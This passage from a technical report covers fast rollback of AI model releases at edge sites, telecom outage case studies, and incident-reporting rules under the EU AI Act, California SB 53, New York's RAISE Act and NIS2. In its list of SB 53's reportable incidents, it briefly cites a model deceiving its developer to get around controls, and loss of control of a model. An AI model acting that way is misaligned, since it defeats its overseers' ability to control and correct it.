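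The instant route needs its own restrictions because people will use it for convenience. An operator could require whoever makes a change to name the attack it is meant to stop, and require a second person to approve the change. The December change to the testing tool would have failed the first requirement.

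## Keeping the previous version ready to run

In November 2025, Cloudflare sent an older feature file to every server in six minutes. Going back to an older version of a program usually takes much longer because each server has to install and start it. Salesforce avoids most of this delay by leaving the old version running.

### Salesforce's ten-minute rollback

Salesforce Edge is the layer of servers that receives requests for the company's applications, blocks attacks and passes the rest on. It has at least 21 locations and handles 1.5 trillion requests a month. *Inside Salesforce Edge* (Chhabria, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why a worldwide rollback used to take 8 to 12 hours. Kubernetes runs copies of the software in units called pods. Each pod took several minutes to start, and engineers staggered the starts to avoid overloading the clusters. A region could take nearly an hour,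 and engineers rolled back one region at a time. That caution makes sense for a new release, but in a rollback it left the last regions running the bad version for hours.

Salesforce now uses blue-green deployment, in which two full sets of pods run side by side and only one receives customers' traffic. Suppose the blue set is running version 1:

1. The deployment software reads a label to find out which set is active, and installs version 2 on the green set.
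2. It tests version 2 there, before any customer reaches it.
3. It changes the label to green, so new connections go to version 2. The blue set keeps running version 1 at full size.
4. If version 2 turns out to be bad, engineers change the label back to blue.
5. A separate job connects to every green pod and makes it close its open connections. Customers' software reconnects and reaches version 1.

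Without the last step, some customers would stay on the bad version for hours, because changing the label affects only new connections.

Automatic scaling caused the hardest problem. Kubernetes adds or removes pods according to how busy their processors are, so it would have shrunk the idle set, leaving it too small to handle a sudden return of all the traffic. The engineers made both sets scale to the size the busier one needs. If 100 green pods are running at 90% of capacity and the target is 60%, both the green set and the idle blue set grow to 150 pods. The engineers considered Argo, an open-source deployment tool, but it could not coordinate scaling in this way. It is also designed to switch traffic at a routing layer, and Salesforce Edge is itself that layer.

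Chhabria and colleagues give no figure for the spare capacity, but equal numbers of pods imply roughly twice as many as the traffic needs. Salesforce has a strong reason to pay for the extra pods. Its 99.99% availability target allows 52 minutes of downtime a year, according to *Defending 20 Trillion Transactions*, by Chakrabarty, Singh and Chhabria. An eight-hour total outage would use about nine years of that allowance, although a bad release often affects only some requests.

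The published evidence that the method works is the ten-minute figure, measured from the decision to roll back, and one real incident. In that incident, engineers rolled back worldwide quickly enough to keep a serious fault from reaching the company's highest severity level.

The method also keeps only one earlier version running. When engineers install version 3 on the idle set, it replaces version 1. If they then discover a fault in version 2, they have no older version to switch to. This matters more for AI models, because people can take days to recognise bad answers, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Operators should therefore also keep several older releases on disk.

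### Fitting a 70-gigabyte model

The following example is illustrative. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The time to send it to a site depends on the spare bandwidth there:

| Spare bandwidth | Minimum time to receive 70 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 15.6 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 9 minutes 20 seconds |
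| 10 gigabits a second | 56 seconds |

Sending a copy of the model to each of 4,400 sites means moving 308 terabytes, which would take almost seven hours through one 100-gigabit connection at the centre. If each site keeps the old release, an emergency rollback doesn't have to wait for this transfer. A 10-terabyte disk has room for about 140 copies of a model this size.

GPU memory is much tighter. Akamai is installing the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA says has 96 gigabytes. One copy of the model leaves 26 gigabytes for the conversations it is processing, and two copies would need 140 gigabytes. Lenovo Press recommends the card for language models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the example is already at the upper end.

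Salesforce's method fits on one card with a smaller model. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, take up 60 gigabytes and leave 36 for conversations. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would also make room for two copies, but the operator would have to test the 4-bit version as a new release.

### Reloading the old release from disk

A site with one card and a 70-gigabyte model has to remove the bad release before it can load the old one. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) used four solid-state drives that together read 25 gigabytes a second. At that speed, reading 70 gigabytes of weights would take about three seconds.

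The rest of the start-up takes much longer than loading the weights. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on servers that had never run them. The models took 57 to 85 seconds to start, and loading the weights accounted for 5% to 11% of that. For one 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds, while compiling the model for the GPU took 24.4.

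Loading matters more for big models. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports start-up times of around 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion parameters. A model with 235 billion took 236 seconds, including 162 for loading. The 70-billion-parameter models were probably stored at two bytes per parameter, which would make them twice the size of the example, but the storage was also faster than many edge sites would have. Two to three minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate for the example.

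An operator can shorten the start-up by saving the compiled code together with the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that 34 megabytes of saved code cut the start-up by 27 seconds. The serving software looks up this code by a key that depends on the installed programs, so a site that has upgraded those programs may have to compile again. A faster GPU helps little. Kabakibo and colleagues compared the H100 with the cheaper L40S and found almost no difference in most steps, because most of the work ran on one or two processor cores.

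Better serving software helps much more. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov report in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that Cloudflare's own program, Infire, can start Kimi K2.5, a model of about 560 gigabytes, in under 20 seconds, and that only the speed of the drives limits the loading time. Most operators don't write their own serving software, but the result shows that most of the two to three minutes is avoidable.

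Suppose the illustrative site, with its 20 requests a second, has eight cards that each run a copy of the model, and each card takes two and a half minutes to reload. If the operator reloads them all together, the site misses 3,000 requests. If the operator reloads them one at a time, the site keeps seven-eighths of its capacity, but the job takes 20 minutes. The faulty release answers about half of the 24,000 requests that arrive in that time, so if it gets one answer in 100 wrong, it gives about 120 bad answers. Reloading one at a time is better if the model has become too wordy, but the operator should stop all eight cards at once if it gives dangerous medical advice.

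Yuan and colleagues shorten the interruption by starting the incoming model's process while the outgoing model is still answering. The new process does everything it can without the GPU, then waits for the old one to free the memory. Combined with their other improvements, this made the interruption 4.6 to 11.8 times shorter than with two standard serving programs.

### Faster ways to switch

vLLM has a "sleep mode" that moves a model's weights from the GPU to the server's main memory and keeps its process alive, including the compiled code. Waking a large model takes about 3 to 6 seconds, compared with 30 to 100 or more for a full reload. The largest model in the tests had about 59 gigabytes of weights on each of four GPUs, so the example should wake in a similar time. An operator could put the old release to sleep when the new one arrives. In a rollback, it would discard the faulty weights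 and wake the old release.

This is probably the best choice for a site with one card, provided the server has 70 gigabytes of main memory to spare. A server with eight cards would need 560 gigabytes. vLLM warns operators to expose the commands only on trusted networks, since anyone who can reach them can stop the service.

Keeping the old release loaded on a spare card avoids even those few seconds. NVIDIA's reference design includes servers with two cards and servers with up to eight. In a two-card server, keeping the old release on one card halves the capacity. In an eight-card server, the operator could leave one card on the old release and let it keep serving an eighth of the users. No card sits idle, and the operator knows that the old release still works. After a rollback, though, the site has only an eighth of its capacity until the other cards reload.

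The operator could also send requests elsewhere while a site reloads. Akamai's control plane already chooses among edge, regional and core locations. This works well for a few sites. If each card handles 2.5 requests a second, as at the eight-card site, diverting requests from 44 sites takes about 350 spare cards, and diverting them from all 4,400 takes about 35,000. With enough spare cards for 44 sites at a time, reloading all 4,400 would take 100 rounds of two and a half minutes, or just over four hours. Diversion also adds delay, and a hospital's prompts may have to stay in the country.

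Some releases change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter with 0.3% as many parameters as the example model takes up 420 megabytes. A site could receive it in under four seconds over a 1-gigabit link, or keep several versions in GPU memory and switch by changing the adapter named in its requests. Yuan and colleagues cite several systems for serving many adapters, including S-LoRA, which was designed for thousands at once. Returning to an old adapter doesn't help if the fault is in the base model or the serving software.

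| Option | Estimated time to switch | Cost of being ready | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release on disk | 2 to 3 minutes | 70 gigabytes of disk | The site loses capacity while it reloads |
| Old release asleep in main memory | About 5 seconds | 70 gigabytes of main memory per card | A server restart loses the sleeping copy |
| Old release on a spare card | Seconds | Up to one extra card for each active one | Expensive at small sites |
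| Diversion to a regional site | Seconds | Spare cards already running the old release | Too little capacity for a worldwide fault |
| Old adapter | Seconds or less | A few hundred megabytes | Fixes only faults in the adapter |

Every site should keep the old release on disk, since disk space costs very little. Sleep mode or a spare card is worth adding where two or three minutes without service would cause real harm.

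### Getting large files to many sites

Sites still have to receive each new release, and sometimes an older one that they have deleted. Dragonfly, which Alibaba open-sourced in 2017, reduces the load on the centre by having machines share files. One machine, the seed, downloads the model from its source. Dragonfly splits the files into small pieces, and a scheduler assigns which machines exchange them. A machine can pass on each piece as soon as it arrives.

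CNCF (2026), the open-source foundation that hosts Dragonfly, gives the example of a 130-gigabyte model and 200 machines. If each machine downloaded its own copy, the source would send 26 terabytes. With Dragonfly, it sends about 130 gigabytes, or 99.5% less. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the machines still receive 26 terabytes in total. Dragonfly's developers also report sending model weights "at a hundred-terabyte scale" to hundreds of machines in minutes.

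Splitting the file makes a large difference to the time. Suppose every site can send and receive at 1 gigabit a second. If sites could share only complete copies, the number of copies would double every 9 minutes 20 seconds, and reaching 4,400 sites would take 13 rounds, or about two hours. Now split the model into 1,000 pieces that each take 0.56 seconds to send. With perfect scheduling, the minimum time for k pieces and n machines, including the source, is:

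(k + ⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1) × 0.56 seconds = (1,000 + 13 − 1) × 0.56 ≈ 9.4 minutes

That is only a few seconds more than sending the model to one site. A real network would be slower, since sites have unequal links and customers are using those links too. CNCF's example also assumes that traffic between the machines is free, as it usually is inside one data centre. An edge operator may do better with relays. The centre could send one copy to each of 40 regional hubs, 2.8 terabytes in all, and each hub could pass it on to 110 sites. A hub with a 10-gigabit connection would need about 1.7 hours to send the model to all its sites.

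Within a site, a server can copy a model directly from another server's GPU memory. On a fast data-centre network, NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* copied the 806-gibibyte DeepSeek-V4 Pro and its compiled code this way, cutting start-up time from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) describes a similar method at the video company Runway. In a rollback, direct copying works only if some GPU still holds the old release, which is another reason to leave that release on one GPU.

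### What a rollback leaves behind

After a rollback, the previous release handles new requests, but any data the faulty release has already written remains until someone finds and removes it.

Stored answers are the easiest to deal with. If the semantic cache labels each answer with the release that produced it, the operator can delete the faulty release's answers everywhere, including at sites without a GPU. Without such labels, the operator has to empty the whole cache.

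Serving software keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process repeated text again. These results depend on the model's weights, so vLLM's developers tell operators to clear them after reloading a model from its deeper sleep level, which discards the weights. Cloudflare keeps some of these results on disk, where they could outlast a restart. Chen and colleagues report that at busy times Cloudflare's servers reuse results for 80% of the text they receive. With an empty cache, the servers would have to process all of the text instead of 20%, five times as much, just as the site comes back into service.

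Mistakes can also persist in conversations after a rollback, because each request to a model normally includes the conversation so far. If a patient got advice from the faulty release to stop taking his blood thinner, that advice will be in the input to the previous release, which may build on it. The application can start a new conversation or remove the affected answers, but it needs a record of which release produced them.

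An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other programs, may also save notes for later. Cloudflare offers separate storage for agents' state, called Durable Objects (Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, *Powering the agents*). This is useful because the notes survive a change of model, but false notes survive too. Suppose a dental practice's agent wrongly records that a patient has no allergies. After a rollback, the old release will read that note and treat it as true. Restoring the notes from a backup would remove the error, but also every correct note made since the backup. Recording which release wrote each note is better, because staff can then review only the suspect ones. The old release must also be able to read notes in the new release's format, which engineers should test before the rollout.

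Rollback can't undo an action outside the system, such as an email or a payment. If the agent cancelled 30 appointments by mistake, the practice needs a list of them so that it can call the patients, and some of the slots may already have gone to other people. The agent's software should therefore log each action and the release that was running. It could also delay actions that are hard to reverse by a few minutes or ask a person to approve them. A patient who stopped taking his medicine because of the faulty model also needs a phone call, even if the operator has already replaced the model.

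Rolling back also restores the old release's faults, including any jailbreak that the new release had fixed. Operators can reduce this problem by releasing the safety filter separately from the model, so that they can restore the old model and keep the new filter. They should test that combination before they need it, because it may never have run at any site.

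## When the repair cannot reach the machine

A site can return to an old release in seconds, but only if the operator's command arrives. Some faults cut the connection that would carry the command, and others stop the machine from starting. A good copy of the model on the site's disk is then no use until somebody connects another way or drives to the site.

### Rogers, July 8, 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, lost mobile, internet and telephone service nationwide for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. The country's telecom regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

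Rogers was on the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core, the central routers that carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' local networks to the core. These routers learn routes to the rest of the internet through one protocol, BGP, and share routes within Rogers through another, OSPF. The filter had controlled which routes passed from the first to the second. Without it, the distribution routers flooded the core with internet routes. The core routers did not limit how many they accepted, so they ran out of memory and processing capacity, and by 4:58 they had stopped carrying traffic.

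Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating because earlier phases had succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating had fallen to low, which meant no laboratory test and no senior approval. An AI operator could easily make the same mistake by treating five smooth updates to a model's weights as strong evidence that a sixth update, which changes the serving software, will also go smoothly.

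Engineers normally repair routers through a management network, which is reserved for monitoring and maintenance. Rogers ran its management network over the core, so when the core failed, it lost both. The network operations centre had no backup line from another company, and most staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. They took just over two hours to reach the centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites.

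Without remote access, engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night, so they were unsure which one to reverse. At first they focused on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers then let phones back onto the network gradually, because millions of phones registering at once could have overloaded it again.

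Rogers chose most of the remedies itself. It limited the number of routes its routers accept, built a separate management network, bought backup lines from other companies and gave SIM cards to everyone on its incident teams. It also decided to split the mobile and fixed-line cores, at a cost of 261 million Canadian dollars. Xona Partners judged these measures satisfactory and recommended more, including drills that go beyond tabletop discussion. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, the regulator CRTC noted that the company had confirmed carrying out all the measures.

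### A separate way in

When the network they normally use to manage equipment fails, telecom operators repair the equipment over a separate connection, called out-of-band management. At an edge site, this could be a small box with its own modem, wired to the router's console port and to each server's management controller. The controller is a tiny computer that keeps working when the server's operating system has crashed. Through it, an engineer can read the last error messages, turn the power off and on, or start the server from a spare copy of its operating system.

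The separate connection has to work when the operator's main network fails. At Rogers, a modem with the company's own SIM card would have failed too. Xona Partners recommends lines from other companies and suggests satellite links for the most important sites. Staff also have to be able to log in during the outage, which they could not always do at Cloudflare. At an assumed $20 a month per site, modems at 4,400 sites would cost about $1.1 million a year. The modems also give attackers another way in, so the operator has to guard them as carefully as the main control plane.

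A slow modem can carry commands but not large model files, so the old release needs to stay on the site's disk.

Automatic rollback can also protect routers from bad changes. After making a change, the engineer has a few minutes to confirm it. If the change has cut the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router restores its earlier settings. Rogers had not turned this feature on. Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have helped with the distribution routers, and it would have been useless if the engineer had confirmed the change before the core began to fail. An edge site could use automatic rollback for changes to its network settings, with a timer long enough for problems to appear.

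### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks on customers' computers, using small files the company regularly sends it that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule introduced that February. These rules had 21 fields, but the Falcon software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in the first rules CrowdStrike sent out, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. On July 19, a new rule put a specific condition in that field. The program that checks files before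 release was written as though all 21 values would be supplied, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines, Falcon read past the end of the list. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the replacement. Somebody had to start each of these in a repair mode and delete the file. Some machines downloaded the replacement after several restarts, so fewer than 8.5 million needed manual repair, though probably still millions.

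By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. It includes machines that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the affected machines was still down.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and started releasing these files in stages. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

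A bad model release is usually easier to withdraw than the CrowdStrike file. If a model produces bad output, or even crashes its serving software, the server's operating system normally keeps running and can accept a repair. Updates to the layers underneath, such as the operating system, GPU driver, security software and network settings, are more dangerous. An operator should set each server to switch to a previous copy of the whole system after, say, three failed starts. It should also roll out updates to these layers more slowly than model updates, even when they look routine.

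### Counting the visits

The following example uses the 4,400 illustrative sites again. An update leaves 5% of them unreachable, and the operator has 20 repair crews that can each visit two sites a day:

4,400 × 0.05 = 220 visits

220 / (20 × 2) = 5.5 days

| Share of sites that need a visit | Visits | Time for 20 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 1.1 days |
| 5% | 220 | 5.5 days |
| 25% | 1,100 | 27.5 days |
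| 100% | 4,400 | 110 days |

If out-of-band management can repair four-fifths of the 220 sites, the crews need to visit only the other 44 and finish in just over a day. The operator would need 100 crews to finish as quickly by visiting every site. Staged rollout also limits the number of visits. If the first stage contains only 44 sites, an update that stops every machine it reaches requires at most 44 visits.

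These times are optimistic for remote areas, where a crew might manage one site a day, and they assume that every crew has keys, spare parts and no other work. Crews should bring the model files on a drive so they don't have to wait for a download. The order of visits matters because the average site waits almost three days if visits are spread evenly over the 5.5 days. The operator can send crews first to the sites whose users have no good alternative.

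### Failed emergency calls at Optus

Everyone knew something was wrong during the Rogers outage, but the Optus outage of September 18, 2025 was less obvious because ordinary calls still connected by another route. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of emergency calls from several Australian states and territories failed on the Optus mobile network. Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure* that the outage was linked to two deaths.

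The main public account is a review led by Kerry Schott, which Optus (2026) says its own board commissioned. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes the review at length and criticises it. Engineers from Nokia, an Optus contractor, were upgrading 18 firewalls and had finished 15 without trouble. Before upgrading the sixteenth, an engineer with doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted its traffic first. The written procedure from 2022 left out that step, and three reviewers had missed the omission.

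Alarms went off at both companies. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused a false alarm. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the firewall afterwards did not notice the rising rate of failed calls. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which could not reveal a regional failure.

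Telstra, a rival of Optus, answers Australia's emergency calls before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra saw no unusual change in call volumes either. The missing calls never reached Telstra, and there were too few of them for their absence to stand out against its daily averages.

The Schott review blames "a lack of care about a critical service". Surfing Complexity objects, convincingly, that the engineers followed the procedure they had been given, and that the review never explains why they chose it or why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time. An operator that concludes only that its staff should be more careful will keep monitoring the same national total. In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging that it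 broke the emergency-call rules 1,005 times.

Totals can hide a broken AI site in the same way. If one of 4,400 equally busy sites stops answering, the network's total falls by only 0.02%, so the control plane also has to compare each site with its own normal traffic. Regular test prompts work better for rare but important requests, such as questions about medicines, as they do for safety filters at small sites. Australian phone companies have to limit test calls to the emergency number, but AI operators don't face that limit with test prompts.

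### Maintenance windows and trial sites

Telecom operators usually change their networks in a maintenance window, a few hours at night when a mistake will disturb the fewest customers. The Rogers and Optus outages both began with changes made in such a window, as did Telstra's in July 2026. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, describes how staff replaced the housing of a time server in Melbourne. The server came back at 2:50 a.m. and began sending the mobile network the wrong year, 2006.

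Telstra had given the job its highest risk rating, but nobody checked afterwards that the server was giving the right time. Large numbers of alarms began arriving at 4:20. Support staff couldn't find a record of that night's work or the right people to call, and the two engineers who had done the job were on compulsory rest. At the peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, according to Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved*.

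A maintenance window should therefore end with a test that the equipment does its job, and someone who understands the change has to stay available into the next day. This is even more important for AI models, because while a fault that crashes the software will probably appear at 3 a.m., one that spoils one answer in 400 may not appear until the site gets busy, after the people who installed the release have gone to bed. Making only one risky change in each window also helps engineers know what to reverse.

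Before changing a whole network, telecom engineers try the change at a few working sites, much like canary sites. Choosing these sites is difficult because cell sites vary widely. Across 8,000 LTE base stations, researchers counted 747 distinct combinations of about 250 settings, so ten trial sites could cover at most ten of them. An edge operator can make its trials more reliable by buying the same servers for every site and avoiding local adjustments.

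Researchers at AT&T have studied how to schedule the rest of the rollout. A software upgrade usually takes a base station out of service. *Coordinating Rolling Software Upgrades for Cellular Networks*, by Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues, points out that upgrading stations one at a time disturbs users the least but takes the longest. If each site needs half an hour and the nightly window lasts four hours, upgrading 4,400 sites one at a time takes 550 nights, while upgrading 50 at once takes 11. An AI operator should avoid putting neighbouring sites in the same batch, because each may have to handle the other's requests.

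Different teams can also get in each other's way. *Minimizing Effort and Risk with Network Change Deployment Planning* (de Andrade, Mahimkar and colleagues) describes several groups working on the same or dependent equipment, each with its own plan, and proposes software to coordinate them. On an edge network, the teams that maintain the power supply, update the GPU drivers and release models would all need to share one calendar. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes CORNET, a broader system for both planning changes and verifying their effects. By then, a large operator had used CORNET for three years on services that included 4G and 5G networks.

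### What a cut-off site should do

A site that has lost its control plane may still be able to answer nearby users while it waits for repair. The operator has to decide in advance whether the site should keep serving them.

The case for letting a disconnected site keep running its model is that most lost connections have nothing to do with the model. If a digger cuts a cable, the release that worked a minute earlier still works, and shutting it down turns a small fault into an outage. Stopping every site that loses contact would also mean that one control-plane failure could switch off the whole network. But if disconnected sites keep running, the operator can't withdraw a dangerous model from a site it can't reach, and anyone who wanted to keep using a withdrawn model could unplug the management link.

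Stopping immediately avoids that problem, and it suits a service that could do serious harm or has a good substitute nearby. But an attacker could then shut down a site by cutting its cable, and trucks that switch off their radios near explosives could not use their models when they needed them.

One compromise is to give each site a signed authorisation that expires, like the lists in The Update Framework, and have the control plane renew it every few minutes. If the operator withdraws the release, connected sites stop using it at once, and a disconnected site stops when its last authorisation expires. A site can therefore run a withdrawn model for no longer than the time limit, provided its software enforces that limit.

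A simple calculation shows how long the limit could be. Let p be the chance that the operator has withdrawn the release since the site lost contact, b the share of a withdrawn release's answers that are harmful, and h the number of unanswered requests that would be as bad as one harmful answer. Stopping becomes the better choice when:

p × b × h > 1

If the operator withdraws a release twice a year on average, the chance p grows to roughly 2t/365 after t days, so the limit should be about 365/(2bh) days. The table assumes that one answer in 1,000 from a withdrawn release is harmful.

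| One harmful answer is as bad as | Time limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 unanswered requests | About 18 days |
| 100,000 unanswered requests | About 44 hours |
| 1 million unanswered requests | About 4 hours |

A dental practice's appointment line might belong in the first row, and a model that advises patients about medicines in the last. The values of h are judgements, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten. If another site can take over the requests, stopping causes only a little delay, so the limit should be much shorter.

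The main argument against expiry is that a long failure at the centre eventually stops every site. A 24-hour limit would run out about two hours before the end of an outage as long as the one at Rogers. The operator can reduce this risk by sending renewals over the out-of-band connection too, since each is only a few hundred bytes.

Expiry also depends on the site's clock being right. If a fault like Telstra's set the clock back to 2006, an authorisation due to expire tomorrow would seem to have 20 years left. A program that also checked the start date would reject the authorisation as not yet valid, and every affected site would stop at once. It is safer for each site to measure the time since its last renewal with a counter that only moves forward, and to raise an alarm if the date on its clock jumps.

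A site that can't answer requests should stop completely and refuse new connections, so that applications can try another site or pass the caller to a person. During the Rogers outage, the radio masts stayed on although the core network behind them had failed. Many phones therefore stayed connected to Rogers and did not look for another network that could have carried a 9-1-1 call. An AI site that accepts requests it can't answer would likewise keep users from getting help elsewhere.

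## Who must act, and how soon

A working rollback is no use until somebody decides to run it, and when three companies share a service, each may wait for another. The following example is illustrative. A pharmacy chain rents capacity at 300 of a telecom operator's edge sites. Its app answers customers' questions using another company's model. On Monday the operator installs the supplier's new release, and every site looks healthy. The app handles 2,000 questions a day at each site, a fifth of them about doses, and the new release gets one dose in 1,000 dangerously wrong:

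300 × 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 120 dangerous answers a day

On Thursday, a customer goes to hospital after taking too much of a painkiller, and her family complains to the pharmacy. The pharmacy has the record of her conversation with the model, the operator can stop the model, and the supplier can repair it. In December 2026, most AI laws would not require any of the three to report the incident.

### The EU's AI Act

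The AI Act places most of its duties on two roles. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The pharmacy is probably both, and the supplier is separately the provider of a general-purpose model.

An operator that only rents out machines seems to be neither. The Act has its own definition of "operator". In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that definition lists providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not companies that supply computing. A telecom company that sold the assistant under its own brand would be a provider, and one that resold the supplier's product might be a distributor.

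The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to act, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

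If the pharmacy had bought its app from a software company, it would have to tell that company first. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. A pharmacy that learns of an injury on Friday evening could therefore take on those duties by Saturday evening.

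These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it is presumably postponed too.

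Even then, the pharmacy's app may not be high-risk. The Act lists emergency triage systems, but an appointment line would not qualify. An app that works out doses for individual patients may be medical software, and the EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to report serious incidents. The pharmacy should settle the app's classification before launch because it determines which deadline applies.

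The supplier may already have to report serious incidents too, since this duty also applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Ansari. The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI systems would not help the pharmacy much, since building a commercial app on open weights does not make the app open-source.

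### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Hosting someone else's model does not make an operator a frontier developer.

Models small enough for most edge sites are also far below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need:

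10²⁶ / (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 238 trillion tokens

Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The legal count of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a tenant's adapter would add very little. A tenant that heavily fine-tunes a very large open-weight model should take legal advice, because it may have to count the original training as well as its own.

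The wrong doses would probably not be reportable even if the supplier's model were above the threshold. In the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
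- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Bad advice about painkillers would not qualify, even if it injured 60 people.

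Tampering is the most relevant category for an edge network. If an intruder at an unstaffed exchange altered a frontier model's weights and a patient was hurt, the developer would have to report it. California allows 15 days, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both laws require disclosure within 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The operator would probably discover the break-in first, but neither law requires it to tell the developer, so the contract should set a deadline, in hours, for doing so.

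In both states, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so an operator can report one voluntarily. California also encourages developers to report such incidents involving smaller models.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. One clause might apply to operators, because it allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file that statement, so the legislature probably meant the penalty for them. An operator can protect itself by checking the state's public list of developers that have filed.

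Ansari criticises such thresholds because they are based on training compute and leave out inference compute. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts at each question. The argument for a training threshold is that it spares small companies. California's legislature openly accepted this trade-off, noting that models less advanced than those at the frontier may eventually need a separate law.

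### Telecom and network-security rules

Operators have older reporting duties, mostly for outages and attacks. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required carriers to notify it of large outages, often within two hours of discovery. An outage usually qualifies if it lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes, the equivalent of 30,000 users losing service for 30 minutes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write rules requiring reports of major cyber incidents within 72 hours.

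The EU's NIS2 directive covers telecom operators, content delivery networks, cloud companies and data centres. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Tampered weights clearly qualify, but the supplier's faulty release is harder to classify because the sites are running the software that everyone approved. An operator in doubt loses little by sending the early warning.

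| Rule | Whom it binds | First report due | Does it cover the wrong doses in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No, postponed |
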